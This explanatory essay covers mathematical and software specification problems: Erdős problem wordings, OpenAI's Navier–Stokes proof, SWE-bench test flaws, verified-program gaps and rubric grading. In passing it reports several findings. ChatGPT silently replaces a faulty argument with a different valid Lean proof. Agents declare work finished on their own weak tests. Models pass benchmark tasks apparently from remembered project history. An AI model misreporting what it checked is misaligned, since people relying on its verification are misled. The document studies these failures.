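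Tao said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. The 1997 texts do lack a hypothesis that appears in the 1996 paper, but this does not show whether Erdős left it out by mistake. Alexeev thinks Erdős probably intended a different formulation and may have missed the simple solution when he changed the hypotheses. In the forum thread, Bloom raised the possibility that Erdős knew the easy solution, had the hard version in mind and miswrote it, but he called this pure speculation and gave a reason to doubt it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his coauthors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have posed the easier question in earnest.

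These accounts conflict less than they seem to because they refer to different texts. Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had proved a version of the problem that Erdős posed in at least one source, though that version is easier than the one from 1996. We don't know whether it also differs from what Erdős intended in the 1997 text, and he is no longer alive to ask.

Bloom has since changed the wording on his website to keep the harder version open. Such changes are common. Alexeev reports that the wording of problem 488 also changed after Aristotle disproved the version it was given. Counterexamples from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, led to so many revisions that in December 2025 none of the Lean formalizations on the site came from it. Rewording is reasonable when, as Joseph Myers put it in the thread, it can keep the intended idea and rule out the easy argument. But if the intended idea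 is uncertain, a maintainer could dismiss any easy solution as an answer to the wrong question. *Formal Conjectures* helps by allowing several formalizations of one informal problem and forbidding changes to published snapshots, so anyone can look up which statement a proof was for.

### Repairs that nobody disputes

In other cases the written problem was plainly not what its author wanted. Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has integer coefficients and cannot be factored. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that f(n) is not divisible by p^(k−2) for any prime p. According to *Formal Conjectures*, several attempts to formalize this showed that it needed more hypotheses. The revised problem requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and it excludes any polynomial whose values are all divisible by p^(k−2)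 for the same prime p.

Without these conditions the answer is no, for uninteresting reasons. If k is 3, no prime may divide f(n), so f(n) must be 1 or −1, and a cubic takes those values at most six times. The condition on primes rules out polynomials such as n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8. For a polynomial of degree 5, the question asks for values that no cube of a prime divides. Every value of this one is a multiple of 8, the cube of 2, because five consecutive numbers always include a multiple of 4 and another even number.

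Problem 728 was trivially true in the version that *Formal Conjectures* first translated. The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. That version required a and b to be larger than some fixed fraction ε of n, and a + b to exceed n by more than C log n for a constant C. For any ε below 1, one can choose a = b = n. Both products are then n!·n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large.

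There is more than one way to exclude this answer. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, suggests requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n. *Formal Conjectures* instead took ε to be small and added the requirement that a + b be less than n + C′ log n for a second constant C′.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, operated by Kevin Barreto, produced a proof that satisfies both repairs. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which reduces the problem to finding m and k such that the binomial coefficient (m+k choose k) divides (2m choose m). For example, with m = 5 and k = 2, 21 divides 252, so a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10 is a solution. The number of times a prime p divides (2m choose m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. A counting argument shows that, for any large M, some m between M and 2M has enough carries for every relevant prime.

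Sothanaphan writes that people regard this as the first Erdős problem an AI system fully resolved on its own. But he also describes the problem as asking how large the gap a + b − n can be. The theorem gives gaps of any chosen multiple of log n, and Tao observed that the same method gives gaps of e^(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually exceeds every multiple of log n. So the proof shows that logarithmic gaps occur but doesn't find the largest possible gap.

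Nobody defends the literal reading of problem 728, because it has a one-line answer. The easy version of problem 124 needed a real argument, and apparently nobody had published one in nearly thirty years, though few people may have looked. Its easiness is therefore much weaker evidence that Erdős meant something else.

### What the Navier–Stokes prize asked

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. The official problem description, by Charles Fefferman, gives four statements, and proving any one of them would win the prize.

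| Statement | Setting | External force | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded space | None | Every suitable smooth start leads to motion that stays smooth forever |
| B | Motion that repeats periodically in space | None | The same as A |
| C | Unbounded space | Smooth force allowed | For some smooth start and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
| D | Motion that repeats periodically in space | Smooth force allowed | The same as C |

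On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms whose speed grows without bound in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. The fluid's total energy stays finite throughout.

A and C can both be true, if fluids never break down on their own but do so under certain smooth forces. For A to be false, some fluid must break down with no force acting on it. That would imply C, since a force of zero is smooth. OpenAI's theorem therefore leaves open whether A is true.

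The Brazilian magazine Superinteressante reported in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that mathematicians were debating whether the proof answers the original question. Some of the doubt came from a mistake about the prize. Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* said the Clay Institute had specified the version without a force, but statements C and D of the prize problem explicitly allow one.

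There are strong reasons to accept the proof as an answer. Fefferman, who wrote the specification, said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Much of the difficulty was also in keeping the force smooth, so the force is not a loophole. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced singularities by combining infinitely many layers of motion, each with a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize. In OpenAI's solution, the terms that describe the motion grow without bound but cancel so precisely that the force they require stays smooth.

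There is also a case for excluding the force. Without one, a fluid at rest stays at rest, so this example cannot show what a fluid does by itself. *IMOW* (2023), a set of notes that restates the problem, explains that the version without a force focuses on the fluid's intrinsic behaviour. Fefferman gave Quanta a similar reason for studying fluids without walls: "without a boundary it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff." Someone persuaded by this could reasonably want to remove the force too. OpenAI itself treats forced and unforced blow-up as different results for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

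The official specification was not wrong, since its author included the force deliberately and OpenAI's theorem satisfies the specification. But people wanted different things from the problem, and those who cared most about unforced fluids still don't have an answer.

More proof checking cannot settle this disagreement. Leonardo de Moura told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had run the proof through checkers they built themselves, and it passed. A commenter on Lance Fortnow's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) thought a wrongly coded problem statement was more likely than a bug in Lean. OpenAI at least did not write the Lean statement from scratch. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement came from its collection, and OpenAI adapted only technical details such as notation and imports.

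### A proved theorem and an unchecked paper

OpenAI released a paper in ordinary mathematical language alongside the Lean proof. In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two do not match.

People use the word "autoformalization" for two tasks. In one, somebody has already translated a theorem statement correctly, and an AI system turns a written proof of it into Lean. The system succeeds if Lean accepts the result. In the other, the system translates a whole text, including every definition, lemma and argument, and each part must keep its meaning.

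A system asked to formalize a proof can produce a valid one by ignoring the proof it received. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). The error shows at x = 0, where the wrong factorization gives −1 and the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the right factors. Lean's acceptance confirmed the theorem, but anyone who took it as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

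Something similar happened with Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. The lemma takes a smooth function F on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) and finds a function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker.

The paper breaks F into waves of different frequencies k. If F has m + 4 derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Solving the equation can enlarge each wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by |k|^m. The result shrinks like 1/|k|³, so the sum converges, since in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof uses a sum with fourth powers and so needs one more derivative. The paper's bound appears to be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but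 it has not been checked in Lean.

They found a larger difference in the proof that two solutions of the constructed problem must coincide. The paper bounds a pressure term by the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space, and the argument for it differs substantially.

Whether these mismatches are errors depends on what the formalization was for. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalizations of the "results presented in" the paper. The Lean proof is adequate if "results" means the main theorem, but not if it includes the lemmas as written. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Readers can rely on the Lean proof to learn whether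 blow-up occurs, but they have to check the paper's argument if they want to use Lemma 8.6 in other work.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could perform the second task reliably for every text. They imagine a textbook that gives a polynomial equation containing a number n and several unknowns. Its author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, N and r do not exist. In that case, Bastounis and colleagues say, a faithful translator must refuse to translate the passage.

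Lean can hide this problem. The equation x₁ + x₂ = n always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no n qualifies. But the Mathlib function that finds the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore sets N to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the identity.

Deciding in general whether N exists is harder than the *halting problem*, the task of telling whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. For any program, there is a polynomial equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. N therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Someone with an oracle that could answer every halting question could ask it about inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. They would eventually find an input on which the program never stops if there is one, but otherwise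 they would search forever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this difficulty in every case, and that more elaborate definitions lead to still harder problems, without limit.

This theorem rules out a single method that answers correctly for every such text. It doesn't imply that any particular text is impossible to check. The equation x₁ + x₂ = n can be settled quickly, just as programmers often prove that a particular program stops, although no general method exists. The theorem also doesn't cover a translator that may answer "I don't know".

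The example may not be about translation. A translator could write, "There is a smallest n for which the equation has no solution, and for that n the identity holds." Lean can express this for any polynomial, whether or not such an n exists. The sentence records what the textbook's author claimed, and it is false if there is no such n. No algorithm can always decide whether the sentence is true, but a translator can write it without deciding that.

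Experience is a better reason to doubt that AI systems can translate whole books. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Its paper reported that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined them, as saying he could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI models.

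Checking the statement of the Navier–Stokes theorem is a much smaller job. The kernel checks the proof, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, so a reader has to compare only the statement and its definitions with Fefferman's description, for example to confirm that the force must be smooth and the energy finite. Careful readers still make mistakes, but the error rate in the expert-reviewed *Annals of Mathematics* statements is a better guide to that risk than a theorem about all possible texts.

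## What do passing tests and verified programs show when the specification is incomplete?

Readers could check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes statement because Fefferman had written down what a proof must establish. Most software has no such description. Its working specification is usually a *test suite*, a list of inputs and the output the program should give for each.

A test suite is a partial specification. It fixes the output for the inputs on the list and leaves every other output open. The function below should report whether a year is a leap year, and four tests come with it:

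```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024)
assert is_leap(2000)
assert not is_leap(2023)
assert not is_leap(2026)
```

All four tests pass, but the function gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. There are 2^9999 ways to answer yes or no for every year from 1 to 9999. The four tests rule out all but 2^9995 of them, and only one of those is correct for every year.

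If a colleague runs the suite on ten more machines, it passes on all of them. Those runs might reveal a faulty installation, but none of them will test 1900, because 1900 isn't on the list. A *coverage* tool, which records the lines of a program that the tests execute, doesn't help either. The function has one line, so the tool reports 100% after the first test.

Testing more inputs would help only if the expected answers were right. The function is wrong for three years in every 400, so a hundred tests with random years would include at least one of those years about 53% of the time. Each test's expected answer comes from a *test oracle*, which is often just the programmer's own idea of what is right. A programmer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year could test all 400 years and find no error, because the expected answers for those three years would be wrong too.

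Coverage tools measure neither problem well. *TestPrism* (2026) classified the errors in 286 failed attempts by language models to write tests. In the largest group, the tests exercised the relevant behaviour but gave the wrong verdict on it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when the code under test is faulty, coverage is only weakly related to whether the tests catch the fault.

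### Wrong patches that pass

The best evidence on AI-written code comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 in which AI agents fix problems in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and the benchmark runs tests the agent has not seen. The developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, not to distinguish every correct fix from every incorrect one. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI and a group of software engineers judged fair in 2024.

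In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

These scores give a rough value for s, the chance that a wrong artefact satisfies the specification. If the stronger tests are right and every patch the original tests rejected was wrong, the top agent got 311 of the 500 tasks right and 189 wrong, and the original tests accepted 83 of the 189 wrong patches. That makes s about 0.44, so passing the original tests raised the odds that a patch was right by a factor of only 2.3.

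GPT-5 wrote the new tests in steps. Its first batch exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests to execute more of the relevant lines raised this number only to 198, but tests aimed at plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

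The stronger tests also had errors. In 53 tasks, they required details of the developers' fix that a correct alternative might lack, and Yu and colleagues had to correct those tests. With those tasks excluded, the stronger tests reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One issue was about making part of Django, a web framework, pass a database password through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion but passed the original tests, which used only text passwords. They fail the stronger test, which uses a password that isn't text. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so someone who thinks passwords are always text could call the stronger test too strict.

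Estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong depend heavily on how thoroughly people check. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, found 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified, but its tests reject only 105 of the 11,041 that Yu and colleagues collected. The 169 also include patches that passed because the benchmark misread the test results, a fault in the checker rather than the specification. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two other studies, in which 12.75% of one agent's patches and an average of 7.8% of three systems' accepted patches were wrong.

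Sometimes the developers had written a suitable test, but the benchmark didn't run it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that scores were inflated because the benchmark ran only the test files that the developers' fix had changed.

The problem is older than SWE-bench. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave two benchmarks of small functions about 80 times as many tests, and models' scores dropped substantially. Those benchmarks are now too easy to be very informative. In a pilot for *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a coding agent solved 19 of 20 tasks from the EvalPlus versions.

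### Right patches that fail

A study of accepted patches can find only tests that are too weak, so finding tests that are too strict requires looking at failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

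In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One issue was a request to add support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails before any test runs.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues with one change, and their tests covered all three, but the benchmark gave agents the text of only one. The tests matched what the developers wanted, so the fault lay in the description. An agent that followed the description exactly would fail the tests.

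If all 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could legitimately score above 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A pass on such a task is better evidence that the model was exposed to the project's later history than that it can fix the problem. For both reasons, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

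SWE-Bench Pro had similar faults. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Frontier models had nevertheless gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so models must be passing some of the broken ones. A few of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. In others, a model may guess the detail that the tests require or remember it from training.

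OpenAI's agents judged that the tests check too little in only 4.1% of the tasks, and its engineers in 9.4%. Yet Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro by 16.5 percentage points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. This is probably because OpenAI's reviewers examined only tasks that the filter had flagged, partly from the records of failed attempts, and a task with weak tests produces few failures. Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed.

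One SWE-Bench Pro task has tests that are both too weak and too strict. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the operator "is not one of" behaved like "is one of". The developers later fixed this, but according to the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the benchmark's tests come from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and requires the answer "false", so a program with the bug passes and a correct one fails.

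SWE-bench Verified is still used, with warnings. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, and reports scores on 484 of the 500 tasks.

### Passing the tests and being merged

Developers who maintain a project want more from a patch than a fixed bug. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

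That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 fixes by human developers, all of which the projects had merged years before, and they accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time scored 50%.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but rejected others only because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The result therefore does not mean that half of the accepted patches were wrong. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

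The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. On an ordinary task, then, a patch usually fails because it is wrong. OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks don't contradict this, because OpenAI had selected the tasks that were hardest for a strong model.

### When one misreading produces the code and the tests

SWE-bench at least uses tests written by developers rather than by the agent. In everyday use, the same agent often writes the program, the tests and the report that all tests pass.

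If a programmer believes that every year divisible by four is a leap year and adds `assert is_leap(1900)`, the faulty function will pass and a correct one will fail. The code and the tests agree because both follow from the same misreading. Sion and April call this a common-mode failure.

In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), five language models wrote solutions to tasks from three benchmarks. The researchers kept faulty solutions, favouring those that failed the fewest reference tests, and had models write new tests. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them without the code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

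Even models that had not seen the code missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find. A model may also misread the same task description both when it writes the program and when it writes the tests. These figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, distinguished tests that miss a bug from tests that require it. They took 318 faulty Java methods from real projects, along with the developers' repairs, and had 11 models write tests. A test requires the bug if it passes on the faulty method and fails on the repaired one. For example, one method should treat two pieces of text as equal whenever they contain the same characters. The faulty version returned "false" if Java stored them as different types of object, and a model given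 this version wrote a test requiring "false".

| What the model saw | Tests that require the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code and a description of its purpose | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| The description alone | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% |

A model wrote each description from the faulty code, with instructions to state what the method was for. Adding this description to the prompt barely helped when the code was still there. Using the description without the code helped more, though some descriptions had copied the bug. In practice, someone still looking for the bug would not have the repaired code in the first row.

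About 94% of the tests that passed on faulty code also passed on the repaired version, so tests miss a bug far more often than they require it. More capable models were not safer, since those that wrote the most bug-catching tests from repaired code also wrote the most bug-requiring tests from faulty code. They evidently read the code closely and assumed its behavior was correct.

In these experiments the misreading starts in the code. *Coding Triangle* (2025) comes closer to a misreading of the requirement, because the same model solved a programming problem and wrote tests for it. When a correct solution supplied the expected answers, the models' programs scored at most 5% higher than on the official tests. When the models also supplied the expected answers, the programs scored up to 40% higher. On some problems that a model failed completely, its own tests still returned "Accepted". Most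 of the inflation seems to come from wrong expected answers rather than easy inputs, though the two sets of inputs differed.

A second agent can help if it doesn't inherit the first one's reading of the specification. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services and compared tests written by the agent that had built the services with tests written by a verifier that started afresh from the specification. The verifier caught more of the faults and pointed out ambiguities in the specification, though a few of its expected answers were wrong. Switching the verifier to another company's model did not increase the number of faults caught. But the original programs were correct, so the builder had not misread anything important. The experiment therefore shows that a fresh verifier tests cases the builder missed, but not whether a different model would avoid the builder's misreadings.

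When an agent relies on its own tests, the mistakes they miss can make its later work fail. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten current agents sequences of 20 requests on the same project. The agents declared each request finished once their own tests passed, and hidden tests by the project's developers checked the result. The agents completed 95% of single requests when they started from correct code, but only 51% of the sequences. A request that followed an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one that didn't.

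Telling the agent only that "verification failed" after each failed request, and letting it try one repair, raised the share of completed sequences to 59%. That message contained information that the agent's own tests lacked. But the hidden tests are also a specification, and Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge measuring agreement with fixed tests rather than with what a user wants.

### What a theorem about a program covers

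For a program f with a precondition and a postcondition, a correctness theorem usually has the form

for every input x, if Pre(x) holds, then Post(x, f(x)) holds.

A proof that a program meets its specification establishes nothing about inputs outside the precondition, or about any property the postcondition leaves out. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function called `inc` that subtracts 1 from a number. The function is provably correct as long as nobody has specified that `inc` should add.

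Published proofs can have gaps of this kind even when the program is sensible. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes two theorems about a function in Plonky3, a cryptographic library. In each round of a protocol, the function decides how many times to halve a problem, subject to three limits. The first theorem is that the result never exceeds the maximum for a round, and the second is that, when no further input is waiting, the result never overshoots the final size. An AI prover called Aleph proved both in February 2026.

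A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems and never halve anything. The theorems apply only when the function returns a result, so a function that always stopped with an error would satisfy them too. Neither theorem covers the third limit, the distance to the next input. The real function returns the smallest of the limits that apply, so there is no reason to think it is wrong.

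For another part of Plonky3, Klaus and colleagues proved that the program meets a stronger specification, which requires the output to equal the value given by a definition in a mathematical library. Because this fully determines the output, an error could enter only through the library's definition, the precondition or the translation of the original Rust program into Lean.

All these theorems are about the Lean version, so they apply to the Rust code only if the translation is faithful. One of the translation tools, Hax, is known to change the meaning of certain Rust constructs, so Klaus and colleagues used it only for simple functions that it handles reliably.

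A larger example is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. In April 2026, one of its main theorems was a round-trip guarantee that if the data took up less than one gigabyte, applying `decompressSingle` to the output of `compress` would give back the original data at any compression level. By June, the precondition in the version that Lean presented was only that the data fit within a maximum output size chosen by the caller.

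The round-trip theorem would hold even if `compress` and `decompressSingle` both returned their input unchanged, but then no file would get smaller and zlib files made by other programs would not open. lean-zip also has proofs of further theorems about the format, and it passed zlib's test suite. The tests cover only particular files, but they check agreement with the existing zlib, which the round-trip theorem leaves out.

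### Bugs outside the proof

In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found no bugs in the verified optimisation passes of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but they found bugs in its unverified front end.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. Most were at the boundary with unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about the network, the files or the operating system. A few were in the specifications or the verification tools.

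*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of the lean-zip library. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on a program it believed to be correct. The agent spent a night *fuzzing* the library, running it on altered and malformed files to see whether it crashed. In about 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs cover.

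The first was a crash in the part of lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the unpacking code requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory. Nobody had stated or proved any theorem about this code, so the fault was in the unverified code surrounding the verified part. The post also describes it as a missing specification.

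The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, but a 64-bit machine counts only up to 2^64 − 1 and then starts again from 0. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program then tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them, which can overwrite other data. Every proof about a running Lean program rests on the assumption that the runtime is correct, and this bug made that assumption false. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean, and a fix was awaiting approval.

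A crafted ZIP file could trigger the runtime bug only because the archive code passed on a size stated in the file without checking it. Trying to prove that the archive code never requests more bytes than the file contains would have exposed the missing check, and adding the check would have stopped such a file from triggering the runtime bug. Running the existing proofs through more kernels would have found neither the missing check nor the runtime bug.

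Fuzzing needs no description of the right output because it only detects crashes and memory misuse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that such a tool checks a program against something other than the expectations of the model that wrote it. But a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing. The round-trip theorem rules out that error for data that lean-zip itself compressed.

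## What happens when several judges share one rubric or answer key?

A fuzzer can't check whether medical advice is safe or a legal argument is sound, so such work needs judges, who may be people or language models. To keep judgements consistent, people often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade law exams, recommends having a program add up the points, because language models make mistakes in addition. On a panel, several judges work separately, and the organisers average their scores or take the majority verdict on each criterion. The rubric is then the specification, and the judges are the checkers.

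### A dangerous answer with full marks

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "I take warfarin. What can I take for back pain?" Warfarin thins the blood, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. The author of the question writes a ten-point rubric:

- The answer names a painkiller sold without a prescription (4 points).
- It gives the usual dose and daily maximum (3 points).
- It says when to see a doctor (2 points).
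- It uses plain language (1 point).

Three judges apply this rubric to four answers.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol, with dose and advice on seeing a doctor | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ibuprofen, with dose and advice on seeing a doctor | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Paracetamol, with advice on seeing a doctor but no dose | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Only advice on seeing a doctor | 3 | 3 | 3 |

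The judges disagree only about whether the third answer uses plain language. A common measure of agreement, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. It is 1 when the judges' scores match on every answer, and here it is 0.99.

The ibuprofen answer could put the patient in hospital, yet it ties for first place because it meets all four criteria. Every judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric is too weak because it does not mention drug interactions.

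Adding a criterion may not be enough, because the weights are part of the specification too. If avoiding dangerous interactions earns two more points, the ibuprofen answer scores 10 out of 12, still ahead of the paracetamol answer without a dose, which scores 9. Nagl reports that people who write about German law exams want each marking sheet to define in advance which errors should lower the whole grade. A similar rule could fail any answer that recommends a dangerous combination.

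### What agreement statistics measure

*Reliability* is how consistent a score stays when the judge or the occasion changes. *Validity* is how well the score measures what people want to know, here whether the advice is good. The intraclass correlation uses only the numbers in the table, so it would still be 0.99 if ibuprofen were safe to take with warfarin.

A good rubric improves reliability. In a German mock exam that Nagl cites, the spread between human graders was 5.25 points on an 18-point scale without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one. But some benchmark developers report only how well their judges agree with each other. For one set of Brazilian judicial exams, the developers reported agreement of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 among their language-model judges, but did not compare them with human examiners.

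In a Polish study, a language model received an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, then graded three judgments written by models. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The criteria may have put too little weight on such errors, or the model may have missed them. Nagl notes that nobody tested whether an explicit rule about fundamental errors would have changed the model's scores.

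Agreement with human examiners is better evidence of validity than agreement among models, but correlation is an incomplete measure of that agreement. Two sets of grades can correlate perfectly even if one is three points higher throughout. That difference would not affect a ranking, but it could change who passes.

Low agreement suggests that a criterion is ambiguous or that some judges are misapplying it. But the intraclass correlation can also be low because the answers are alike. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found a correlation of only 0.466 on exam questions without a published rubric, compared with 0.944 or more on the others. The judges' scores for a given answer were about as close as on most other questions, but the judges gave every answer nearly the same mark, which left little variation between answers to measure.

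### Separating rubric errors from judge errors

Suppose the rubric had required answers to avoid dangerous interactions, but all three judges believed that ibuprofen was safe with warfarin. They would again give the dangerous answer full marks. This time the judges would be at fault, and revising the rubric would help only if it named ibuprofen.

Two comparisons can show whether the rubric or the judges' ignorance caused the error. One keeps the rubric but has a pharmacist apply its original four criteria. If the pharmacist also has to award ten points, the other judges' ignorance is not the cause. The other comparison keeps the original three judges but adds interactions to the rubric. If they then mark the answer down, the rubric was at fault. If they still award full marks, they lack the necessary knowledge.

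Lin made both comparisons using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six versions of two language models wrote answers and graded them against the official marking standards. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained only 0.2%. More expensive models gave almost the same scores as the cheap ones.

Lin then had the same judges grade 12 of the questions with parts of the rubric removed. The intraclass correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when Lin removed only the detailed criteria. When Lin also removed the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but on questions where they needed the official answer, the differences between scores shrank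 by about two-thirds.

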